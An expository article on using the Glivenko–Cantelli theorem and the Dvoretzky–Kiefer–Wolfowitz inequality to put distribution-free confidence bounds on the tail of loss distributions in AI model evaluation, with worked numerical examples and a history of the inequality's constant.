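# Confidence bounds on the tail of a loss distribution with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality and the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem

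## Loss distributions and their tails

A confidence bound on the tail of a loss distribution is an upper limit on how often a system will perform worse than some chosen level. A tester calculates it from a finite number of test cases, with a stated degree of confidence. Two results in probability theory make such bounds possible without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, which Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved in 1933, shows that the distribution of losses in a sample approaches the true distribution at every level at once as the sample grows. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1956, limits how far apart the two distributions are likely to be after a given number of cases.

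Researchers have since used these tools to test machine-learning models. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) does so because a bound on a model's average loss is not enough in applications where the distribution of its errors matters.

### Losses and thresholds

A loss is a number that scores how bad a system's behaviour was on one case, with larger numbers meaning worse behaviour. It may be an error in dollars, as for the house-price model in *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation* (Hult, Zachariah and Stoica, 2022), or the length of an answer, as in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which studies chatbots that run on and waste computing power. Many safety scores lie between 0 and 1. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) scores text with Detoxify, a classifier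 that outputs a probability that the text is toxic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) weights rule violations by AI agents, which act through software tools, at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

On some scales a higher score is better, so the tester has to reverse them to get a loss. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) turn a summary-quality score r into the loss 1 − r, so a score of 0.8 becomes a loss of 0.2. They use the word "risk" only for a summary of the losses over a whole population. For example, a toxicity score of 0.7 for one answer is a loss, while a 2% rate of answers scoring above 0.5 is a risk.

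The threshold, t, is the loss level above which losses are of interest. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used an automatic judge that scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. The mathematics does not determine this threshold. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical study. Two people reading the same test results may therefore care about different thresholds.

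### Distribution function, tail probability and quantile

The distribution function F(t) is the true probability that the loss is at most t. The tail probability S(t) is the true probability that the loss exceeds t, so S(t) = 1 − F(t). For an invented model on the five-score scale, the two might look like this:

| Loss t | Probability of exactly t | F(t) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
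| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0 |

As t rises, F never decreases and S never increases. S(t) counts only losses strictly above t, which matters on a coarse scale like this one. If answers with a loss of 0.75 or more count as harmful, the harmful share is S(0.5) = 0.02, because no answer can score between 0.5 and 0.75. S(0.75) = 0.005 leaves out the answers that score exactly 0.75.

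The p-quantile is the smallest loss level t for which F(t), the fraction of cases with loss at most t, is at least p. In the table, the 0.95-quantile is 0.25. The 0.99-quantile is 0.75, because F(0.5) is only 0.98. In finance, "value at risk" means a quantile of the loss.

All these quantities depend on a population of cases, so a tester has to decide what counts as a case and where the cases come from before S(t) is defined. Eshra and colleagues stress that a tail probability belongs to a model together with a distribution of prompts, and their estimates for the same model varied substantially when they changed that distribution. They also made each model's answer a fixed function of the prompt, so the only randomness was in which prompt was drawn. Angell and colleagues instead held a question fixed and looked at the spread of a model's answers to it over repeated runs.

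Small values of S(t) matter because deployed systems handle many cases. Angell and colleagues point out that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query produces about one harmful output a day.

### What a test reveals

The tester never sees F, only n scored cases. The empirical distribution function F̂(t) is the share of those cases with loss at most t, and Ŝ(t) = 1 − F̂(t) is the observed tail share. The test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if the tester draws each one separately from the same distribution. Bounds computed from i.i.d. cases hold for that distribution, and they carry over to deployment only if users' cases follow it too. For this reason, Zollo and colleagues include the condition in their assumptions, as do Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*.

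Take ten invented losses, already sorted:

0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.95

Eight of the ten losses are at most 0.5, so F̂(0.5) = 0.8 and Ŝ(0.5) = 0.2. F̂ is a step function of t that stays flat between observed losses and rises by 1/n at each one, except at 0.05, where it rises by 2/n because two cases have that loss.

Statisticians call the sorted losses the order statistics and write them L₍₁₎ ≤ L₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ L₍ₙ₎. They give the sample quantiles directly. The 0.9-quantile of the ten losses is L₍₉₎ = 0.60, and so is the 0.85-quantile, because only eight of the ten losses are at or below 0.40.

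The order statistics, which are the n losses sorted by size, divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, counting the one below the smallest loss and the one above the largest. If the loss varies continuously, so that ties do not occur, a new loss is equally likely to land in any of the gaps, whatever the distribution F. Hult and colleagues prove this by symmetry, because among n + 1 losses from the same source, each is equally likely to be the largest, the second largest and so on. Before a ten-case test begins, the chance that an eleventh loss will exceed the worst of the ten is therefore 1/11. With 10,000 cases, the chance that the next loss will exceed the worst is 1/10,001. The tester can calculate these chances without knowing anything about the model, but the argument does not show how large the new worst loss would be.

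### Equal averages, different tails

Zhou observes that almost every benchmark of language-model safety or quality reports a mean, but two models with the same mean loss can have different tails. In a hypothetical example, model A has loss 0.02 on half of all cases and 0 on the other half, while model B has loss 1 on one case in 100 and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean loss of 0.01. Model A's loss never exceeds 0.5, but model B's does with probability 0.01, so model B fails completely about 100 times in 10,000 uses. Model A's loss is more likely to exceed a threshold of 0.01, which it does in half of all cases, compared with one in 100 for model B.

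For a loss between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area under the curve S(t) from t = 0 to t = 1. Model A's curve has height 0.5 and width 0.02, and model B's has height 0.01 and width 1, so both models have a mean of 0.01. The mean does put some limit on the tail. A rectangle of width t and height S(t) always fits under the curve, so S(t) cannot be larger than the mean divided by t. With a mean of 0.01, S(0.5) can be anything from 0 to just under 0.02.

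A severity-weighted average has the same weakness. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that commits low-severity violations (weight 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits high-severity violations (weight 1) in 1% of tasks. They report both factors alongside the score, so readers can tell the two agents apart, and they exclude safety from their overall reliability average. They say they are concerned about an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

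*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, using a harm score that can exceed 1. Ranking the models by mean score gives almost the same order as ranking them by conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average score over the worst 5% of prompts. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places. Gemini has the higher mean (0.463 against 0.449), but Claude has the higher CVaR (3.782 against 3.499).

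Zhou tested four open-weight models on 30,000 toxicity prompts each and found that the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly it thins out, gave no information beyond the mean and the average of the worst tenth. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left only 100 losses in the tail, adding noise to a model's inputs had seemed to change its tail shape markedly. At 30,000 prompts the difference was about a thirtieth as large.

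A mean may be good enough for ranking models, but it is much less useful for a promise about individual cases. The house-price model that Hult and colleagues tested had an average error of about $35,000, but to be 90% confident of covering the next single error, they had to allow for one of nearly $80,000. Zollo and colleagues compared 20 candidate instructions for a chatbot, and the one with the best average helpfulness broke their toxicity limit, which required 92.5% of answers to score no more than 0.05. Their experiment shows that choosing a system by its average on one measure can miss an unacceptable tail on another. It does not show equal means with unequal tails, because the average measured helpfulness and the tail measured toxicity.

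### How often the model fails, and how often the test misleads

Zollo and colleagues wanted to be 95% confident that their toxicity limit held. This confidence level is separate from the 92.5% in the limit itself, which means that up to 7.5% of the chatbot's answers may be more toxic than 0.05. The largest tail probability the organisation will accept is therefore 0.075. The 95% describes the testing procedure, and its complement, 5%, is the failure probability δ, which is the chance, over the draw of the test cases, that the stated bound is false. A tester may happen to draw an unusually tame set of cases, and the bound will then be too low.

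Suppose 1,000 teams test the same model, each on its own draw of 10,000 cases, and each publishes an upper bound on S(0.5) with δ = 0.05. The true S(0.5) is the same for all of them, but the bounds differ because the draws differ. On average, at most 50 teams will publish a bound below the true value, and no team can tell from its own data whether it is one of them. If the teams use δ = 0.01 instead, that average drops to at most 10 and the bounds get higher, although the model is no safer or more dangerous. Adding or multiplying δ and the bound on S(0.5) does not give an overall failure rate for the model.

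Statisticians have long made this separation. Young (2017), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, describes tolerance intervals by their "content", the share of the population they capture, and by a separate confidence level that reflects sampling variability. The notation is less settled. Zollo and colleagues use α for the risk the user will tolerate, while Hult and colleagues use it for the chance that the bound fails, which is written δ here.

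### A test of 10,000 cases

The following example is invented, and its numbers are round for convenience. A tester scores a model on n = 10,000 independent cases, with a loss between 0 and 1 on each. The results are:

| Threshold t | Cases with loss above t | F̂(t) | Ŝ(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 0.970 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |

The 9,700th smallest loss is at most 0.5, and the 9,701st is above 0.5. The sample's 0.98-quantile is the 9,800th smallest loss, so it is above 0.5 and at most 0.9.

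The observed shares are estimates, and the true values may be higher. Eshra and colleagues note that n independent draws produce, on average, n times S(t) cases above the threshold t, so there are fewer cases to estimate from as the threshold rises. A model with a true S(0.5) of 0.032 would produce 320 such cases on average, but it would still produce 300 or fewer in about 13% of tests. The zero in the last row is harder to interpret. A model whose loss exceeds 0.99 once in 100,000 cases would produce no such case in this test about 90% of the time. What can the tester claim about S(t) from these counts, at 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and every level in between?

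## Why the bound must hold at every threshold at once

The claim a tester can make from these counts depends on how many thresholds it covers and whether the tester chose them before or after seeing the data.

### One threshold or many

Suppose the organisation decides, before anyone runs the model, that only losses above 0.5 matter. The tester then needs only a pointwise bound, which is valid with confidence 1 − δ at that one threshold. The number of cases with losses above 0.5 behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a biased coin, so the tester can use an exact binomial bound. A uniform bound, which is valid with confidence 1 − δ at all thresholds at once, would also be correct, but it would be looser than necessary because it also covers thresholds that don't matter here.

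If a tester publishes separate upper bounds on S(0.5), S(0.9) and S(0.99), each with a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is between 5% and 15%, so confidence in all three together may be as low as 85%.

The threshold may also change once the results are in. Somebody may publish a bound at 0.99 because no loss exceeded that level and the bound looks best there. Or a hospital may reasonably ask about losses above 0.85 when the test plan only mentioned 0.5. A pointwise bound has its stated confidence only if the choice of threshold didn't depend on the data, while a uniform bound holds for whichever threshold anyone picks later. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies the same idea to conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one. A confidence band for the whole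 distribution function lets users choose the probability after seeing the sets.

Quantiles and tail averages are another reason to want a bound at every threshold. The tester estimates a quantile from the data, so a bound on F at a threshold fixed in advance is not enough to bound it. The sorted losses are enough to bound one quantile at a level fixed in advance, but the average over the worst 5% of cases depends on every quantile above the 0.95 level. Snell and colleagues prove that if one distribution function is at least as high as another at every loss level, then any weighted average of its quantiles is no larger than the other's. A lower bound on F that holds everywhere therefore gives upper bounds on all such averages at once, including ones nobody had thought of before deployment.

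### How often a pointwise margin fails somewhere

A pointwise margin is valid only at a single threshold fixed in advance. The observed share F̂(t) varies from test to test with a standard deviation of √(F(t)(1 − F(t))/n), and for large n its distribution is close to normal. An upper bound with δ = 0.05 at one threshold therefore adds 1.645 standard deviations to the observed tail share. The standard deviation is largest at the median, where F(t) = 0.5 and the margin is 1.645 × 0.5/√n, or about 0.82/√n. For 10,000 cases, this is 0.0082.

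A curve that uses the median's margin of 0.82/√n at every threshold is a false bound if S(t) exceeds Ŝ(t) by more than that margin at any t, even though no single threshold calls for a wider one. Since S(t) − Ŝ(t) = F̂(t) − F(t), the curve fails when the largest value of F̂(t) − F(t) over all thresholds exceeds the margin. Nikolai Smirnov found the limiting distribution of this largest gap. *Computing the Cumulative Distribution Function and Quantiles of the One-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov Statistic* (van Mulbregt, 2018) gives it in a form where, for continuous F, the probability that the gap is at most x/√n tends to 1 − exp(−2x²) as n grows. Setting x = 0.822 gives a probability of exp(−1.35), or about 26%, that the gap is larger than the margin for large n.

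If 1,000 teams each tested the same model, about 50 would publish a false bound at the median, but about 260 would publish a curve that is false at one or more thresholds. To reduce the 260 to about 50, the teams would need x = 1.22, which makes the margin about one and a half times as wide.

The 26% failure rate does not depend on the model if the loss is continuous. Birnbaum and Tingey (1951), in *One-Sided Confidence Contours for Probability Distribution Functions*, start from the fact that a one-sided band has the same chance of covering F everywhere for every continuous F. They find that Smirnov's approximation to this chance is close at n = 50. A sharper approximation that van Mulbregt quotes gives a failure rate of 24% for 100 cases and 26% for 10,000. If the loss takes only a few values, as with the five-score judge, the rate is lower because the bound can fail at fewer thresholds.

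Most of these failures happen in the middle of the distribution. Where S(t) = 0.03, a margin of 0.82/√n is nearly five standard deviations, and the bound almost never fails there. But a tester who cares about tails would not want so wide a margin for a 3% event. The natural alternative is to add 1.645 standard deviations, calculated separately at each threshold. These margins are never wider than the constant 0.82/√n, so they fail in every test where the constant margin fails, and the failure rate over the whole scale is at least 26%. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) warns of the same mistake in comparing many forecasts, where the joint confidence of a set of pointwise intervals is unknown and usually much lower than the stated level.

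### Choosing the threshold afterwards: privacy audits

Privacy audits show how this affects published results. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any single record in its training data. To test whether a training method stays within this limit, an auditor trains models with and without a particular record, scores each one, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. The error rates of these guesses give a lower bound on how much the method leaks.

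Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors tried several thresholds and reported the one with the largest lower bound without correcting the confidence level. When they recomputed earlier audits, the uncorrected bounds exceeded the theoretical maximum up to four times more often than the stated confidence allows. Valid methods gave lower bounds between 5% and 93% smaller than the published ones. An inflated bound can make a correct implementation appear to violate its privacy guarantee.

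Some of these auditors justified picking the best threshold by arguing that, for one common form of differential privacy, every threshold gives the same lower bound in theory. Dorseuil and colleagues answer that this holds only for the true error rates. In a finite sample, noise makes the thresholds give different results, and the best-looking threshold tends to be one where the noise favoured the attacker. A developer who searches for the threshold where a model looks safest has the same problem.

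They compare several remedies. The auditor can fix the threshold beforehand, which is valid, but the threshold may turn out to be a poor choice. The auditor can also choose it on part of the data and compute the bound on the rest, which leaves fewer cases for the bound. The other remedies let the auditor choose the threshold freely on the same data by making the bounds hold jointly, either at a list of thresholds or, with the DKW inequality, at all of them. DKW needs independent scores, so they rule it out for audits that get all their scores from a single training run.

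The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If a tester lists m thresholds in advance and gives the bound at each a failure probability of δ/m, the chance that any of the m bounds is false is therefore at most δ, however strongly the bounds depend on each other. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this rule. Its method fixes a set of candidate thresholds with one part of the data, bounds the risk of each on separate cases, and can then select any candidate without losing the guarantee.

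Splitting δ across several thresholds usually widens each bound only modestly. With three thresholds and δ = 0.05, each bound is allowed a failure probability of 0.0167, and the normal margin rises from 1.645 to 2.13 standard deviations. But the tester has to choose the thresholds before seeing the data, and any threshold between the chosen ones needs a separate argument. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem covers every threshold in the limit of infinitely many cases.

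### The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem

Let L₁, L₂, … be i.i.d. losses with distribution function F, and let F̂ₙ be the empirical distribution function of the first n. Then, with probability 1,

supₜ |F̂ₙ(t) − F(t)| → 0 as n → ∞.

The symbol supₜ is the supremum over t, the smallest number that the gap does not exceed at any threshold. In practice, it means the largest gap. The theorem holds for any F, so the loss may be continuous, take only five values, or have no finite mean.

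According to the *Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences* entry *Glivenko–Cantelli Theorems* (2006), by Peter Gaenssler and Jon Wellner, Glivenko proved the result for continuous F and Cantelli for general F. *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)* (2024) credits Andrey Kolmogorov with an independent proof, published in the same journal and year as theirs. Kolmogorov also derived the limiting distribution of the largest gap. Gaenssler and Wellner note that Alfréd Rényi called the theorem "the fundamental statistical theorem".

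At any single threshold t, F̂ₙ(t) is an average of n numbers, each of which is 1 if the corresponding loss is at most t and 0 otherwise. Their expected value is F(t), so F̂ₙ(t) converges to F(t) with probability 1 by the strong law of large numbers.

One difficulty is that "with probability 1" allows exceptions. For each threshold t, F̂ₙ(t) may fail to converge for some sequences of losses, which have total probability zero. But there are uncountably many thresholds, and uncountably many events of probability zero can together have positive probability. For example, if the loss is continuous, any particular value has probability zero, but the next loss is certain to take some value.

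Even if F̂ₙ(t) converges at every t, the largest gap may not shrink, because the number of cases needed can grow without limit as t varies. Consider a model whose loss is always exactly 0.5, and compare its distribution function with that of a loss which is always 0.5 − 1/n. At any fixed t below 0.5, both functions equal 0 once n is large enough, and at 0.5 or above both equal 1. The second function therefore converges to the first at every threshold. Yet at t = 0.5 − 1/n the gap between them is 1, for every n. (Real test cases from this model would all score exactly 0.5, so the example is only about functions, and it shows what convergence at each point leaves open.)

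Course slides from CUSO, a network of universities in western Switzerland, give an example where sample averages converge for each function but not for all functions at once. Draw n points uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and take all continuous functions on that interval with values between 0 and 1. Each function's sample average converges to its true average. But for any sample, some function equals 1 at every sampled point and is close to 0 almost everywhere else, so the largest gap between sample average and true average is 1, however large n is. The same happens if only polynomials with rational coefficients are allowed. That set is countable, so the failure cannot come from combining uncountably many exceptions. It happens because the set contains too many different functions for a finite sample to estimate all their averages accurately at once. Threshold events avoid this problem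 because they are nested, so any loss that is at most 0.5 is also at most 0.6.

### The proof

The proof bounds the gap at a finite number of thresholds, then uses the nesting to bound it at every threshold between them. McGill University's *The Glivenko-Cantelli Lemma* gives the full proof, and the version below follows the same steps.

Choose a whole number k, which sets how fine the grid is. For j = 1, …, k − 1, let tⱼ be the (j/k)-quantile of F, the smallest t for which F(t) is at least j/k. Let t₀ = −∞ and tₖ = +∞. With k = 20, the finite grid points are the 0.05-quantile, the 0.10-quantile and so on up to the 0.95-quantile. We don't need to know where these points are, since they appear only in the proof.

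Write F⁻(t) for the probability that the loss is strictly less than t. It differs from F(t) only if the loss has a positive chance of being exactly t. By the definition of a quantile, F(tⱼ) ≥ j/k and F⁻(tⱼ) ≤ j/k. From one grid point up to, but not including, the next, F therefore rises by at most 1/k:

F⁻(tⱼ) − F(tⱼ₋₁) ≤ j/k − (j − 1)/k = 1/k.

By the strong law, at each grid point tⱼ, F̂ₙ(tⱼ) converges to F(tⱼ) with probability 1, and F̂ₙ⁻(tⱼ), the share of test cases strictly below tⱼ, converges to F⁻(tⱼ) with probability 1. Because there are finitely many of these averages, 2(k − 1) in total, they all converge together with probability 1, so the largest of their errors, Δₙ, goes to 0.

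A threshold t that is not on the grid lies between two neighbouring grid points, with tⱼ₋₁ ≤ t < tⱼ. Neither F nor F̂ₙ ever decreases, so each is trapped between its values at the two ends. For the upper side,

F̂ₙ(t) ≤ F̂ₙ⁻(tⱼ) ≤ F⁻(tⱼ) + Δₙ ≤ F(tⱼ₋₁) + 1/k + Δₙ ≤ F(t) + 1/k + Δₙ.

The first step holds because every case with loss at most t has a loss strictly below tⱼ. The second uses the error at the grid point, the third uses the spacing of the grid, and the last uses the fact that F does not decrease. The lower side works the same way:

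F̂ₙ(t) ≥ F̂ₙ(tⱼ₋₁) ≥ F(tⱼ₋₁) − Δₙ ≥ F⁻(tⱼ) − 1/k − Δₙ ≥ F(t) − 1/k − Δₙ.

So the gap at every threshold is at most Δₙ + 1/k. If k = 20 and the observed shares are within 0.01 of the true shares at all the grid points, they are within 0.06 at every threshold.

As n grows, Δₙ goes to zero, and the largest gap is at most 1/k in the limit. This holds with probability 1 for each positive whole number k, and because there are countably many such k, it holds for all of them at once with probability 1. The largest gap must therefore shrink to zero, which proves the theorem.

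The proof tracks F⁻ as well as F because F can jump. The invented model from the earlier table has a loss of exactly 0 on 90% of cases, so with k = 10 the quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 all equal 0 and the nine grid points coincide. McGill's notes assume that the grid points are distinct, but Imperial College London's *The Glivenko-Cantelli Lemma* allows them to coincide, as a large jump requires. The proof still works because no threshold lies between two equal grid points. In the example, the only thresholds left are those below 0, where the true and empirical distribution functions are both 0, and those at or above 0, where F rises by exactly 1/k, from 0.9 to 1. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) handles jumps differently, using the fact that only finitely many values can have a probability above any fixed size. The observed share at each of these values is an average that converges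 by the law of large numbers.

### From the proof to a number of cases

Neither the strong law nor the theorem proved from it gives the number of cases needed to make Δₙ small. To get a sample size from the same proof, the tester can replace the strong law with Hoeffding's inequality (1963), which applies to an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that such an average exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²), and the same limit applies to falling short by ε or more. By the union bound, the probability of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).

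Narayan (2026), in *Scalar concentration inequalities*, derives the bound exp(−2nε²) on the probability that the average exceeds its expected value by at least ε. The proof uses the rule that a quantity that is never negative is at least t with probability at most its mean divided by t, for any t > 0. Let Z be the average minus its expected value. For any s > 0, Z ≥ ε exactly when e^(sZ) ≥ e^(sε), which by the rule has probability at most e^(−sε) times the mean of e^(sZ). Because the cases are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, one per case, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²/(8n²)). The probability is therefore at most exp(−sε + s²/(8n)), which is smallest at s = 4nε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

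Reeve (2024) points out in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* that Hoeffding's inequality, applied to F̂ₙ(t), gives a pointwise bound, which holds at each threshold t separately. To keep the error at one threshold within 0.05 in either direction with δ = 0.05, the tester needs 2 exp(−2n × 0.05²) ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 738 cases.

Now suppose the tester wants the same margin at every threshold, and F is continuous, so that F⁻ = F and there are only k − 1 averages to control. The gap is at most Δₙ + 1/k. The grid spacing uses up 1/k of the margin, which leaves 0.05 − 1/k for the errors at the grid points. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the chance that any of those errors is larger is at most

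2(k − 1) exp(−2n(0.05 − 1/k)²).

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of cases for each grid:

| Grid size k | Margin left for the grid points | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0100 | 34,335 |
| 50 | 0.0300 | 4,212 |
| 100 | 0.0400 | 2,589 |
| 400 | 0.0475 | 2,145 |
| 2,000 | 0.0495 | 2,304 |

A coarse grid uses up most of the margin on the gaps between points. A finer grid leaves more of the margin for sampling error, but it adds points where the estimate can be too far off. These extra points increase the required number of cases only logarithmically in k, so the total changes little once the grid is reasonably fine. The best grid has about 400 intervals and needs about 2,100 cases. If F has jumps, the tester must also control the averages F̂ₙ⁻(tⱼ), which raises the number to about 2,300.

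So with this method, covering every threshold instead of one takes roughly three times as many cases. That is still far fewer than some general-purpose arguments require. Zhang's lecture notes *Glivenko-Cantelli Theorem* bound the probability of a gap above ε by 8(n + 1) exp(−nε²/32), which would require about 223,000 cases here. The factor of three arises because the union bound treats the errors at neighbouring grid points as separate chances to fail, although they nearly always occur together, since moving from one quantile to the next changes the status of only one case in 400. The DKW inequality accounts for this overlap and needs only 738 cases for all thresholds, the same number that Hoeffding's inequality needs for one.

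For the invented test of 10,000 cases, the grid argument gives a margin of about 0.024 if F is continuous. With 95% confidence, S(0.5) is at most 0.054, S(0.9) at most 0.027 and S(0.99) at most 0.024, and a similar bound holds at every other threshold. The bound at 0.5 is informative. The bound at 0.9 is nine times the observed share of 0.003, because the margin stays the same as losses become rarer.

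### Rare losses, other events and speed

The theorem concerns the difference between F̂ₙ(t) and F(t), but a tester of rare failures would rather have a bound on the ratio. Alon, Babaioff and colleagues (2017), in *Submultiplicative Glivenko-Cantelli and Uniform Convergence of Revenues*, explain why a uniform bound on the ratio cannot exist in general. In the tail, a finite test always has a largest observed loss, above which Ŝ(t) = 0. If the model can produce larger losses, S(t) is still positive just above that point, so the estimate there is off by 100% of the true value. Testing more cases moves the problem further into the tail but does not remove it.

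The theorem extends beyond thresholds. A tester may score each answer for both toxicity and unhelpfulness, and may want the observed share to be close to the true probability for every event of the form "toxicity at most s and unhelpfulness at most t". Gaenssler and Wellner list several families of events for which the largest gap goes to 0 whatever the distribution, including all rectangles, half-spaces and balls. Half-spaces are useful for severity scores because "a weighted sum of the scores exceeds a limit" is a half-space. The convergence therefore holds for all weights and limits at once, including weights the tester chooses after seeing the results.

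In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a general condition under which the largest gap between observed frequency and probability, over a whole family of events, goes to 0 for every distribution as the sample grows. A family "picks out" a subset of some points if one of its events contains every point in the subset and none of the other points. Apart from technical conditions, the gap goes to 0 if, for some number d, every set of d points has a subset that the family cannot pick out. Threshold events, which have the form "loss at most t", meet this condition with d = 2. For example, no such event contains a loss of 0.6 without also containing a loss of 0.3.

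When the loss is continuous, uniform convergence fails over the family of all finite sets of loss values. A tester who may define failure in any way after the test has much the same problem. If the tester defines failure as "a loss equal to one of the n observed values", the observed failure share is 1 but the true probability is 0, and testing more cases does not narrow the gap.

The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem gives no rate of convergence. Someone who knows only that the largest gap goes to 0 cannot tell whether it is likely to be 0.01 or 0.3 after 10,000 cases. Smirnov in 1944 and Kai Lai Chung in 1949 obtained a long-run rate, the law of the iterated logarithm. According to the *Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences*, the largest gap multiplied by √n and divided by √(2 log log n) has an upper limit of at most 1/2, with probability 1. The gap therefore shrinks only slightly more slowly than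 1/√n. But an upper limit describes what happens eventually, without specifying how many cases that takes, and a tester with 10,000 cases needs an inequality that is valid at n = 10,000.

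## The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality and its proof

Suppose the n losses are i.i.d. with distribution function F. For any margin ε > 0, the one-sided DKW inequality is

P(supₜ (F̂(t) − F(t)) > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²),

and the two-sided inequality is

P(supₜ |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Both hold for every n and every F, so a tester can use them with 10,000 cases or with 50.

### Which side a tail bound needs

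When the gap F̂(t) − F(t) is positive, a smaller share of losses exceeds t in the test than in the long run, so the observed curve makes the model look better than it is. Only a positive gap can make the tail bound false. When the gap is negative, the tester drew an unusually bad set of cases, and the bound is more cautious than it needs to be but still true.

A tail certificate therefore needs only the one-sided inequality. Setting its right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin

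ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The two-sided margin has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses this margin to put a confidence band around F̂, cut off at 0 and 1, when estimating how a simulated system behaves. A tester needs both sides if they also want to claim that the loss exceeds t at least a certain share of the time, for example to show that a model breaks a limit.

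A two-sided margin of 0.05 with δ = 0.05 requires 738 cases, as before, since ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8. A one-sided margin of the same size requires only 600. At δ = 0.05, a tester who uses the two-sided margin for a tail certificate adds a margin about 11% larger than necessary to the observed share.

### The search for the constant

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956) proved the inequality as a lemma in *Asymptotic Minimax Character of the Sample Distribution Function*. They used it to show that, for large samples, the empirical distribution function has the smallest worst-case error of any estimate of F, under many measures of error. The lemma bounds the probability that the largest gap between the two functions exceeds ε by C exp(−2nε²), but the paper gives no value for C, which a tester needs to calculate a margin.

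Birnbaum and McCarty (1958), in *A Distribution-Free Upper Confidence Bound for Pr{Y < X}*, wanted the value of C to work out how many observations a confidence bound of a given width requires. They conjectured that C = 1 is enough for the one-sided inequality. Computer calculations supported the conjecture, but the proven constants were much larger. Luc Devroye and Gary Wise got C below 306 in 1979, and Galen Shorack reduced it to 29. Hu (1985), in *A Uniform Bound for the Tail Probability of Kolmogorov-Smirnov Statistics*, reached 2√2, about 2.83.

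The number of cases depends on C only through its logarithm, since n = ln(C/δ) / (2ε²). For a one-sided margin of 0.05 with δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Constant C | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 306 | 1,744 |
| 29 | 1,273 |
| 2√2 | 808 |
| 1 | 600 |

Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved the conjecture for margins where the bound on the failure probability, exp(−2nε²), is at most 1/2. The two-sided inequality with C = 2 follows for every margin, because at the smaller margins his proof excludes, 2 exp(−2nε²) is greater than 1 and no probability exceeds 1.

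Massart's long proof splits the event "the gap exceeds ε somewhere" according to where the gap first reaches ε, and uses Smirnov's exact formula for the probability of each place. It then compares the sum of these probabilities with an integral for the Brownian bridge, the random curve that the gap multiplied by √n approaches as n grows. For n up to 38, it relies on a computer calculation. Dudley (2011), in *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant*, found an error in one step, where Massart had claimed that a certain function always increases. Computed values on a fine grid agreed with the claim, but when Dudley wrote, neither he nor Massart had a rigorous proof.

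Two later proofs avoid that step. Reeve (2024) gave a much shorter proof and removed the restriction to δ ≤ 1/2, which fully settled the 1958 conjecture. Le Boudec (2026) simplified the argument again in *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart Inequality*.

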